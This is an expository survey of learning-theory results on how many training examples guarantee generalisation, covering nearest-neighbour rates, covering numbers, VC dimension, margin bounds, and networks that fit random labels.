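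Kpotufe proves that averaging over nearest neighbours achieves a squared error of nearly n^(−2/(2+d₀)), with the intrinsic dimension d₀ in place of d. The method works without knowledge of d₀ because a simple rule chooses the number of neighbours, k, for each new input by balancing 1/k against the squared distance to the k-th neighbour. Only the dimension near the new input matters. If each input has 100 coordinates, at most three of them nonzero, the inputs lie on a large collection of three-dimensional planes, and the local dimension is 3. A long curve that winds through a cube and nearly fills it still has local dimension 1, but the sample must be large enough for the new input's nearest neighbours to lie on the same stretch of curve.

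Kpotufe proves a matching lower bound. If the probability mass in a ball grows everywhere as the radius to the power d₀, every learner has an error of at least order n^(−2/(2+d₀)) on some Lipschitz target. With d₀ = 10, this rate requires about 10¹² points for an error of 0.01, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or 8,192.

### Robustness bounds

Nearest-neighbour theorems concern one kind of learner. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, used covers of the inputs to bound the generalisation gap of any learner whose errors change little over short distances. Divide the set of possible labelled inputs into K cells. Suppose that the loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, differs by at most v between a training point and any other point in its cell. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

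gap ≤ v + √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof compares the share of training points in each cell with the cell's true probability. With probability 1 − δ, the differences sum to at most the square root over all cells. Within a cell, the loss varies by at most v.

For a linear classifier with a given margin, they use cells no wider than the margin, with a separate set of cells for each label. All points in a cell with a training point then receive the same prediction and have the same label, so v = 0. With a margin of 0.2 in the ten-dimensional unit ball, K is at least 2 × 10¹⁰, and a gap of 0.1 requires about 3 × 10¹² training points, even more than the smallest net requires. But the theorem allows noisy labels and empty cells, since a cell that new inputs rarely enter adds little to the average error. For linear classifiers, the exponential number of training points comes from the proof,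 as other arguments avoid it.

Xu and Mannor suspected that the dependence on K could be reduced. A 2017 paper claimed to reduce it, but Qian and colleagues refuted the claim in 2020 and showed that √K is unavoidable for some distributions. In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) got around this limit by letting the bound depend on the sample. Their bound replaces K with the number of cells that contain at least one training point, but introduces a factor that grows with ln K.

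The improvement is very large if the data cluster in a few cells. But if each training point sits alone in its cell, the number of occupied cells is n and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Even in good cases, the bound requires a lot of data, about 45,000 training points per occupied cell with 10³⁰ cells, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that the term v also remains.

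Covers of the inputs have recently reappeared in work on neural networks. For each training input, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, take the list of derivatives of the trained network's output with respect to all its parameters. Two inputs with similar lists respond similarly to small changes in the parameters. If a few balls cover all the lists, the network can adjust to noise in only a few independent ways, and the gap is small. The bound uses an effective dimension D, which is at most

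C(r) + r²/λ

for any radius r, multiplied by a factor that depends on the curvature of the training objective. Here C(r) is the number of balls of radius r that cover the lists, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. When training error is low, the gap is of order D/n.

The inputs matter because a cover of them can be turned into a cover of the lists. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d₀, and the lists change gradually from one input to the next, C(r) grows only like r^(−d₀) as r shrinks. With the best r, D grows like λ^(−d₀/(d₀+2)). If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and everything else stays the same, D/n is of order n^(−2/(2+d₀)), which is Stone's rate again.

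In one of the paper's experiments, 2,048 inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. The trained network had 51,712 parameters, and it behaved linearly within each of a number of regions. The number of these regions that contained data was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters. Estimates based on the theory also closely tracked the measured gaps on both synthetic and real data. However, the theorem compares old labels with fresh labels *at the same inputs*, so it limits how far a network fits noise but gives no guarantee at inputs outside the training set.

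Low dimension can also help when the cover consists of predictors. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) considers the classifiers produced by varying the text prompt of a vision-language model, which relates images to text. If the numerical representations of the prompts vary mainly in a few directions, the number of examples needed for a guarantee that holds for all these classifiers depends on those directions.

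### Measuring the dimension of data

The usual way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to see how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a point gives eight times as many neighbours, the data there look three-dimensional. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed a common estimator in 2004. It takes the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, averages the logarithm of the largest distance divided by each of the others, and inverts the result. Distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of about 2.2, while distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 13. The second estimate is higher because in high dimension the nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away.

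In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this estimator to standard image collections. For ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each at the usual size, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the number of neighbours used. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they ranged from 7 to 13. The researchers checked the method on images they had generated from a known number of underlying variables. Classifiers needed more training images when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but the number of pixels made little difference.

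These estimates are rough, and they tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is small, because a reliable estimate requires many close neighbours. They also describe the data only at the distances between neighbouring images in the sample, which may be large. The dimension could be different at smaller distances, and at small enough distances random noise in individual pixels would raise it to the number of pixels.

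### Does the dimension set the pace of improvement?

The loss of a large neural network often falls as a power of the amount of data or the number of parameters. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) proposed that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) developed the idea for both data and parameters in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*.

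For data, they use the net argument with the typical distance in place of the largest. A new input is about n^(−1/d₀) away from the nearest training input. If the network fits the training data, and both the network and the correct answer are Lipschitz, the squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/d₀). If the correct answer is smooth and the network interpolates linearly between training points, the error is proportional to the squared distance, and the exponent becomes 4/d₀. Sharma and Kaplan derived the same exponent for the number of parameters. They confirmed it in experiments where one network learned to imitate another, which let them vary the dimension.

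With d₀ = 43, an exponent of 4/d₀ means that ten times as much data reduces the loss by about 19%. The prediction is attractive because it connects two quantities we can measure separately. But a power law with a small exponent could have other causes, and a fit over a limited range does not show that the exponent holds beyond it.

The effect of noise coordinates on a nearest-neighbour classifier can depend on the boundary between the classes. In *Two Phases of Scaling Laws for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Yang and Zhang (2023) used inputs with ten coordinates. The first two determined the label and were spread evenly over a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, centred on the origin. The other eight were pure Gaussian noise. When the label depended on whether the first coordinate was positive, the error fell quickly as training data was added, and the exponent stayed the same in further runs with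 different numbers of noise coordinates. When the boundary was a sloping line, with the label depending on whether the second coordinate exceeded half the first, the error fell quickly at first and then much more slowly, and the exponent got worse as the dimension rose.

This happens because the noise coordinates account for most of every distance in high dimension. A point's nearest neighbours are then not truly close to it, and the two informative coordinates only bias the vote towards the class that is nearer on average. With the sloping line, that is sometimes the wrong class. The point (0.5, 0.4) lies above the line, but its average squared distance is 1.7 greater to other points above the line than to points below it. About 12% of inputs are likewise nearer on average to the wrong class. Classifying them correctly requires neighbours that are close in all coordinates, and Yang and Zhang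 prove that this takes a sample that grows almost exponentially with d.

They found a similar pattern in real images. The error initially fell at about the same rate on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, but the decline later slowed on Fashion-MNIST. An exponent measured on a small sample may therefore be a poor guide to both the dimension and the gains from more data.

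Work since 2025 has added further reasons for doubt. Bizeul and Klartag's theorem shows that the best achievable worst-case error for Lipschitz targets with Gaussian inputs falls as log d/log n over a wide range of sample sizes, which is not a power law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer a different explanation for the effect of model size. Language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and for many kinds of data the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the model's width. Their measurements on open language models fit this account, which doesn't involve intrinsic dimension. However, the account concerns model size, so it doesn't contradict the dimension-based prediction for data. That prediction is still plausible and has good support in controlled experiments, but it isn't an established law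 for large models.

### Are the measured dimensions low enough?

For the input-net bound, we can put the measured dimensions directly into the volume calculation. If the data fill a ball of radius 1 in d₀ dimensions, an ε-net has at least (1/ε)^d₀ points, so n training points can at best achieve ε = n^(−1/d₀). The table uses the estimates of d₀ by Pope and colleagues.

| Images | Training images | Estimated d₀ | Smallest possible ε | Points needed for ε = 0.1 |
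|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7 to 13 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 10⁷ to 10¹³ |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 26 to 43 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

With both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the bound adds 2ε to the training error τ. For ImageNet this adds more than 1.1. If the correct answers range from −1 to 1, predicting 0 everywhere does better, since its error is at most 1. For MNIST the bound adds between about 0.4 and 0.9, which is informative but weak. These figures are also optimistic, because random points leave gaps in the coverage. Replacing 150,528 by 43 removes almost all of the exponent for ImageNet, but 43 is still far too large for a useful bound.

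At very low dimensions the bound becomes useful, even for a linear predictor with more weights than training points. Suppose all inputs lie on a curve of length 2 that twists through 8,192 dimensions, and the correct answer is w\*·x with ‖w\*‖ = 1. With ten evenly spaced training inputs, every point on the curve is within 0.1 of one of them. These inputs leave at least 8,182 directions undetermined, so they are far from identifying w\*. But if the labels are free of noise, the shortest weight vector that fits them errs only on the part of a new input at right angles to the training inputs, as explained earlier. On this curve that part is never longer than 0.1, and because ‖w\*‖ = 1, the error is never larger than 0.1 either.

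Solving (1/ε)^d₀ = n gives the highest dimension that n points can cover at scale ε, which is d₀ = ln n/ln(1/ε). If the data again have radius 1, the 341 recordings used to train a probe for dishonest answers can form a net with ε = 0.1 only if d₀ is at most about 2.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is about 8.

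## Covering the predictors instead of the inputs (1971 onward)

Many predictors are useful without a guarantee for every possible input. A spam filter that gets 2% of emails wrong is useful even if somebody could write an email that fools it. If we ask only for a small average error under the distribution that supplied the training points, we can cover the set of weight vectors instead of the set of inputs. The number of training points needed then depends on the net's size only through its logarithm.

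### From one predictor to all of them

Suppose somebody picks a weight vector before seeing any data, and the loss at each input lies between 0 and 1. The training error is then an average of n independent numbers, each with the average error as its expected value. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the two differ by more than α with probability at most

2e^(−2nα²).

For α = 0.1, 185 training points bring this below 5%, whatever the dimension.

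The inequality does not apply to a weight vector chosen using the same data, because with enough candidates, some fit the sample by luck. For instance, Frank's classifiers trained on shuffled labels made no training errors but got about half of the new questions wrong.

For a list of N weight vectors fixed in advance, the probability that at least one has a gap above α is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities. Mathematicians call this step the *union bound*. Keeping the sum below δ takes

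n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2α²)

training points. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a million candidates need 876 points, fewer than five times as many as a single candidate.

There are infinitely many weight vectors, so the argument has to use a finite net of them instead. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, works this out for logistic regression, where the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·(w·x))) for a label y of +1 or −1. If weight vectors and inputs have length at most 1, the loss lies in an interval of length 1, which gives the bounded range that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The loss also changes by no more than w·x does.

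Every weight vector w in the unit ball has a point v of the net within ε of it. At every input x, the outputs of w and v differ by at most ‖w − v‖·‖x‖, which is at most ε, so their losses also differ by at most ε. Replacing w by v therefore changes the training error and the average error by at most ε each. If these two errors differ by at most α at every point of the net, they differ by at most α + 2ε everywhere in the ball.

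By the volume comparison, (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ points are enough for the net. Putting this number in place of N gives

n ≥ (d·ln(1 + 2/ε) + ln(2/δ))/(2α²),

which grows like d·ln(1/ε)/α².

Frank's recordings from Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions. With ε = 0.1, the net may need about 10⁵⁴¹⁶ points, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 12,470. For α = 0.1, the formula gives about 620,000 training points, fewer than 200 of which are due to the 95% confidence level. This many training points limits the gap to 0.3, because moving from the net to the other weight vectors adds 2ε. To reduce the total to 0.1, we can set ε = 0.005 and allow 0.09 on the net. The much finer net only doubles the logarithm, and the formula then gives about 1.5 million training points.

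Sutherland makes ε proportional to 1/√n. For weight vectors of length up to B and inputs of length up to R, the gap is then of order BR·√(d·ln n/n). The ln n factor comes from using a single net. Chaining, a method that combines nets of many different radii, removes it.

The bound holds for every weight vector in the ball at once, which makes it a case of *uniform convergence*, so it applies however the fitting procedure chose among them. If the procedure minimises training error, the chosen predictor's average error is within 2α of the best in the ball, where α is now the limit on the gap between training and average error. This follows because the chosen predictor fits the sample at least as well as the best one does, and neither predictor's gap exceeds α.

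### Counting labellings

Moving from the net to its neighbours fails if the loss counts wrong labels, because even a tiny change in the weight vector can flip the label of an input very close to the decision boundary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already given a solution in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They noticed that two classifiers differ on a given sample only if they label some point differently, so it is enough to count the labellings.

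For linear classifiers, they counted the possible labellings by exchanging the roles of inputs and weights. Each training input cuts the space of weight vectors in two, with those that label it +1 on one side and those that label it −1 on the other. Weight vectors in the same piece agree on the label of every training input. If there are two weights and the classifier outputs +1 when w·x is at least 1, the cuts are straight lines in a plane. Four lines make at most 11 pieces and ten lines make at most 56, so the classifier can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings of ten points.

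The *growth function* of a class of classifiers is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that it either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most nᵏ + 1, where k is the first n at which it is less than 2ⁿ. So if there is no set of k points on which the class can produce every labelling, its growth function grows no faster than a power of n.

The largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way is now called its *VC dimension*. In the plane, linear classifiers with an offset can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they fail on at least one labelling of any four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. In d dimensions, the VC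 dimension of linear classifiers is d without an offset and d + 1 with one.

Average error depends on all possible inputs, though, and the growth function counts labellings only on a finite sample. To get from one to the other, Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of n points from the same distribution. If some classifier's training error is far from its average error, its errors on the two samples will probably differ as well, by at least α/2. Only 2n points now matter, so the list of labellings is finite. Shuffling the points between the two samples does not change the probabilities, and for any one labelling a random split seldom puts many more errors in one half than in the other. The union bound then limits the probability of a gap above α to

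4·m(2n)·e^(−nα²/8),

where m is the growth function. Nobody ever has to collect the second sample, which exists only in the proof.

Since m(2n) grows as a power of n, the exponential eventually dominates, and the required n is proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are poor, however. For 4,096 weights and α = 0.1, the formula requires about 35 million points, even with a sharper estimate of m than the one from 1971.

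### Hitting every bad classifier

Fewer points suffice if the labels are free of noise and some classifier in the class is always right. A classifier with average error above α then labels all n random inputs correctly with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−αn). For a million candidates and α = 0.1, the union bound gives 169 points instead of 876. The number of points grows with 1/α rather than 1/α² because the sample only has to include one input that each bad classifier gets wrong, not enough inputs to estimate its error rate.

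*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates this with the concept of a man of medium build, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". A learner sees the weights and heights of random men, each labelled as medium or not, and predicts with the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the medium ones. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its errors all fall in the gap between the two. Along each side of the true rectangle, inside it, runs a strip just wide enough to have probability α/4. If at least one man in the sample falls in each strip, the four strips cover the gap, and the error is at most α. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, 176 men are enough. In 100 dimensions there are 200 strips, and the same argument requires about 16,600 points.

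For linear classifiers the bad regions have more complicated shapes, so the argument uses the Haussler–Welzl ε-net. Suppose the training inputs include at least one point from every *error region* (the set of inputs that some classifier gets wrong) whose probability is at least α. Then every classifier with average error α or more gets some training label wrong, so any classifier without training errors has average error below α.

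Haussler and Welzl (1987), in *ε-nets and simplex range queries*, wanted to speed up searches for the points of a database that lie in a given half-space or simplex. They proved that if a family of regions has VC dimension V, random draws form such a net with probability at least 1 − δ once their number reaches the larger of

(4/α)·log₂(2/δ) and (8V/α)·log₂(8V/α).

Blumer and colleagues extended the theorem from finite sets of points to any distribution, and showed that the error regions have the same growth function as the classifiers themselves. They also reduced the second logarithm to log₂(13/α). They renamed the object an "ε-transversal" to avoid confusion with nets based on distance, but the older name stayed in use.

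With ten coordinates, an offset and α = 0.1, their formula gives about 6,200 random training points. A net of the ten-dimensional unit ball with ε = 0.1 needs at least 10¹⁰ carefully placed points. With 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives 2.3 million points.

### The dimension remains

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1988), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that no learner can manage with far fewer points than the dimension if it has to work for every distribution. Such a learner needs at least on the order of V/α examples.

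To see why, take V inputs that the class can label in every way, such as V inputs at right angles to one another. Give one of them probability 1 − 8α, and divide the remaining 8α equally among the others. Of (V − 1)/(32α) training points, about (V − 1)/4 land on the rare inputs, so on average at least three quarters of the rare inputs, with a total probability of 6α, never appear. The training data contain no information about their labels. If those labels came from coin tosses, any learner would get half of them wrong on average, so its average error would be at least 3α. For 4,096 coordinates and an offset, with α = 0.1, this gives a minimum of 1,280 points. The upper bound is 1,800 times larger, but both are proportional to the dimension.

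Choosing the training inputs by hand does not help much either. In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for ε-nets*, Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach give a simple argument due to Noga Alon. It starts with 3d inputs in general position, all equally likely and all with correct label −1, and any d of them are used for training. Some hyperplane passes through these d inputs, and at least d of the other 2d lie on the same side of it. A classifier that outputs +1 on that side and −1 everywhere else has no training errors, yet it is wrong on at least a third of all inputs. For smaller errors, their main theorem is that in four or more dimensions, some sets of inputs have no Haussler–Welzl net for half-spaces with fewer than about (d/(36ε))·log(1/ε) points. A guarantee for *every* classifier without training errors must therefore include the logarithm, although a particular learner might do better.

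Covering the predictors thus removes the exponential dependence on dimension, but these bounds give no guarantee when n is below d. A linear classifier can then produce all 2ⁿ labellings of a typical sample, and the formula of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives a probability above 1. This is the case for the probe trained on 341 recordings in 8,192 dimensions. The lower bound relies on a distribution in which thousands of rare inputs have unrelated labels, so it does not prove that such a probe must fail. Real recordings may be much easier, but a guarantee has to be based on a measurable property that makes them easier.

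### Length in place of dimension

By the 1990s neural networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights, which VC bounds could not explain. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proposed that the size of the weights matters more than their number. The main argument, which also appears in the conference version, *For valid generalization*, replaces the VC dimension with the *fat-shattering dimension*. This is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way while keeping each output at least γ above or below a level fixed for that point.

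For linear predictors a short calculation shows why d drops out. Let the weight vectors have length at most B and the inputs length at most R, and take 0 as the level for every point. Suppose the class can label k inputs in every way with outputs of size at least γ. Then for any choice of signs s₁, …, s_k, some w satisfies sᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these up gives

kγ ≤ w·(s₁x₁ + … + s_k x_k) ≤ B·‖s₁x₁ + … + s_k x_k‖.

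If we toss coins for the signs, the cross terms cancel on average, and the squared length of the sum averages ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_k‖², which is at most kR². Some choice of signs must do no worse than the average, so kγ ≤ B·R·√k, and therefore

k ≤ (BR/γ)².

With B = R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 points, whether the inputs have 4,096 coordinates or four million.

In Bartlett's theorem, the average error is at most the share of training points with the wrong sign or an output smaller than γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. This can improve on the VC bound without contradicting the VC lower bound, because the learner uses the sizes of the outputs as well as their signs. In the lower-bound construction, the outputs have to be small. A weight vector of length 1 that has to produce arbitrary labels on d perpendicular inputs of length 1 can't give all of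 them outputs larger than 1/√d, and with γ = 1/√d, (BR/γ)² equals d.

The constants in Bartlett's bound are far too large for practical use. In the linear example, the dimension at scale γ/16 can be as high as 25,600, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require more than three billion training points. The VC bound for 4,096 weights requires far fewer. Bartlett's bound was still important because it did not depend on d.

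The theorem also applies to predictors fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1. If the mean squared error on the training points is 0.05, the output can have the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5 on at most 20% of them, because each such point has a squared error of at least 0.25. This gives some theoretical support to procedures that keep the weights small while reducing squared error, such as penalizing long weight vectors or stopping training early.

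### Maurey's sampling argument

The net of weight vectors was so large because it gives different representatives to any two vectors that are far apart, even if their outputs on the data are nearly the same. For a guarantee about errors, it is enough that every predictor's *outputs* are close to those of some representative. *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (Zhang, 2002) compares two ways of building such a cover.

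One uses a sampling argument that goes back to the mathematician Bernard Maurey and also explains the small nets for the diamond-shaped region described earlier. Suppose a point is a weighted average of many corners, each at most 1 away from the origin. We can treat the weights as probabilities and draw k corners at random. The expected value of their average is the original point, and the expected squared distance from that average to the point is at most 1/k. At least one possible draw gives a squared distance of at most 1/k, so some average of k corners lies within 1/√k of the point, however many corners the original average used.

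To apply this to predictors, write the outputs of w on the n training inputs as a list of n numbers. This list is a weighted sum of d lists, where the jth list contains the jth coordinate of every training input and has weight wⱼ. Rescale each of the d lists so that the mean square of its entries is 1, and adjust its weight to compensate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the new weights add up to at most BR. The list of outputs is therefore BR times a weighted average of 2d corners, which are the rescaled lists and their negatives.

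It follows that k = (BR/ε)² draws are enough to match the outputs to within ε, in the root-mean-square sense. There are at most (2d)ᵏ ways to make k draws, so the logarithm of the size of the cover is at most

(BR/ε)²·ln(2d).

For B = R = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this is about 900, compared with 12,470 for the net of weight vectors. With a million coordinates it is about 1,450, while the figure for the net rises to three million. When d exceeds n, we can replace the remaining ln(2d) with ln(2n), because the training inputs span at most n dimensions and can be described with n coordinates.

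Zhang's other method comes from online learning, the study of learners that correct themselves one example at a time. In a simple version, we start from the zero vector and try to imitate w. Whenever the current output at some training input is off by more than ε, we add or subtract a fixed multiple of that input. With the right multiple, each correction reduces the squared distance to w by at least (ε/R)². That distance starts at no more than B², so there are at most (BR/ε)² corrections. The sequence of inputs and signs we used determines the final vector, and with k corrections there are at most (2n + 1)ᵏ such sequences. The resulting cover is about as small as Maurey's, and it matches the outputs to within ε at every training input, as a margin requires, rather than only on average.

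Both covers depend on the inputs in the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly. The imaginary second sample solves this problem too, because the cover can represent the predictors on both samples together.

Sutherland mentions that a simpler method gives a gap of order BR/√n. This method uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. The best agreement between n random signs and the outputs of a weight vector of length at most B is B·‖s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ‖/n, which averages at most BR/√n by the coin-tossing calculation above. For losses like the logistic one, the gap is at most twice this average, plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With B = R = 1, about 1,040 points limit the gap to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The proof using a net of weight vectors required 1.5 million points for 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of them because of the proof method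 rather than the learning problem.

### How many points a margin saves

For classifiers, requiring a short weight vector is equivalent to requiring a large margin. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number does not move the decision boundary, so we can scale them until the smallest correct output on the training set has absolute value 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a weight vector of length 10.

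If a classifier fits all training labels with margin γ, and the inputs have length at most R, then n must exceed roughly

(R/γ)²/α

for an average error of α, ignoring constants and logarithms. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.1 this is 1,000 points in any dimension. If some training points lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, a guarantee that handles any share of such points requires about (R/γ)²/α². With the constants from Rademacher complexity, limiting the excess of the average error over that share to 0.1 takes about 45,000 points.

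By the same rule of thumb, 341 recordings could guarantee an error of 0.1 only if the margin were at least 17% of the length of the longest recording. Unlike the dimension, this ratio is something researchers can measure on a fitted probe.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled how the guarantee depends on the margin, apart from a constant factor. Let p be the share of training points that a linear classifier gets wrong or places within γ of the boundary, and let R = 1. Their theorem says that, with high probability, every linear classifier has average error at most p plus a constant times

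√(p·ln(e/p)/(γ²n)) + ln(e·γ²n)/(γ²n),

with small additions for the confidence level. It applies to every margin of at least 1/√n.

Their paper also traces the earlier bounds. The table compares the excess over p for γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000. It sets all unspecified constants to 1 and omits the confidence-level terms, so it compares only the form of the bounds.

| Bound | p = 0 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
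| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | 0.133 | 0.364 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| McAllester, 2003 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

The latest improvement, which Larsen and Schalburg concede may look small, matters because it matches a lower bound. Grønlund and colleagues showed that for some distributions, there is a fair chance that some classifier has margin γ on the entire sample and yet an average error of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). Any bound that covers every large-margin classifier must therefore include the logarithm, though a bound for one particular learner might avoid it.

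The proof again reduces infinitely many predictors to a finite list. Multiplying the inputs and the weight vector by the same random matrix compresses both into k dimensions, and if k is a large enough multiple of 1/γ², most outputs change by less than γ/4. Rounding the compressed weight vector to a grid then leaves a finite list, and the logarithm of its length is proportional to k. Earlier proofs added separate error terms for the training points and the new inputs whose margins changed too much in the rounding. Larsen and Schalburg showed that the rounding affects both in nearly the same way, so most of the two terms cancel.

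### Noise shrinks the margin

All these guarantees require a large margin or a short weight vector, and a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly can have neither. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are flipped and some weight vector of length 1 still fits every label with margin γ. If we multiply each input by its *correct* label, the classifier's output on the resulting vectors is at least γ for examples with unflipped labels and at most −γ for those with flipped labels. The means of these two groups of vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart.

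But the flips were random, so both groups are random samples from the same distribution. With 0.9n points in one group and 0.1n in the other, the distance between their means is on average at most R/√(0.09n). Together these facts limit the margin to about 1.7R/√n, which is 0.017 for 10,000 training points and R = 1.

More data does not help, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows, keeping the ratio (R/γ)²/n above roughly 0.36. Even with its constant set to 1, Larsen and Schalburg's bound on the average error stays above 0.7, which is worse than guessing. A *soft-margin* classifier, which accepts some training errors to get a larger margin, can avoid this. It can leave the flipped points on the wrong side, in which case p is about 0.1 and the rest of the bound shrinks as n grows.

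The classifier that fits every flipped label may nevertheless predict well. If it does, the reason cannot be a large margin.

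## Predictors that fit noise and still predict well (2016 onward)

By 2016, image-recognition networks often had far more weights than training images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much such networks could memorise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, and again after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives the accuracies of networks trained without a penalty on the weights or any other explicit regularisation.

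| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

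Training on random labels took longer than training on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Regularisation did not explain why some networks predicted well and others did not. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

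In further runs, the researchers randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So when a moderate share of the labels was random, a network memorised the noise and still learned much of the real pattern.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The network first projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, which takes d weights. Its output along this line is piecewise linear, with a bend just before each input. Working from left to right, one can choose the slope after each bend so that the output matches the next input's label.

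### Why a cover of the whole class gives nothing

A guarantee is *empty*, or *vacuous*, if it permits an error as large as would be possible without it. If a class can fit any labelling, every guarantee that holds for the whole class is empty. For example, one could train the small Inception network on 40,000 photographs with correct labels and 10,000 with wrong ones. The experiments suggest that it would fit all 50,000 labels, so it would make no errors on the first 40,000 photographs but misclassify all of the other 10,000. A bound that holds for every network in the class must therefore allow for this one, even if the error is measured only on the 40,000.

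The covering argument leads to the same conclusion. With ten possible labels, n images can be labelled in 10ⁿ ways, and a cover of the class of predictors needs a representative for each. The logarithm of the cover's size is therefore n·ln 10, and the union-bound formula gives a gap of √(ln 10/2), or about 1.07, for every n. Error rates never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative.

If training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, that part must depend on the data, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. A simple part that was the same for all data could not have fitted the random labels, but training error on them was close to zero. Correctly labelled photographs might lead to a much smaller set of networks than random labels do, and the experiments do not rule out a guarantee for that smaller set.

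### A linear classifier that defeats two-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this remaining hope on an overparameterised linear classifier. Each input has a short informative part and a long noise part. The informative part is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D each, so its squared length is about 32. The labels contain no noise. The classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which makes its weight vector the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

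When n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the informative part contributes 2n·u·(2y·u) = 4y to the output on a new input. The noise part contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), about 1. The classifier therefore errs on about 4 new inputs in 100,000.

On a training input the output is about 36y, because the input's own noise part is in the weight vector and adds 32y. Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training input changes the output to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all 1,000 altered inputs wrong. Yet the altered sample was exactly as probable as the original, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

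This rules out a useful *two-sided* guarantee, which limits the difference between average error and sample error in both directions. Such a guarantee may exclude a small share of unusual samples, say a quarter, but must hold for all the others. Whichever quarter is excluded, some sample and its reversed version both remain. The classifier learned from one of them has an average error near 0 and an error of 1 on the other, so the bound must be nearly 1. Shrinking the class does not help, because the argument already considers only classifiers that this algorithm produces, all of which have average error near 0.

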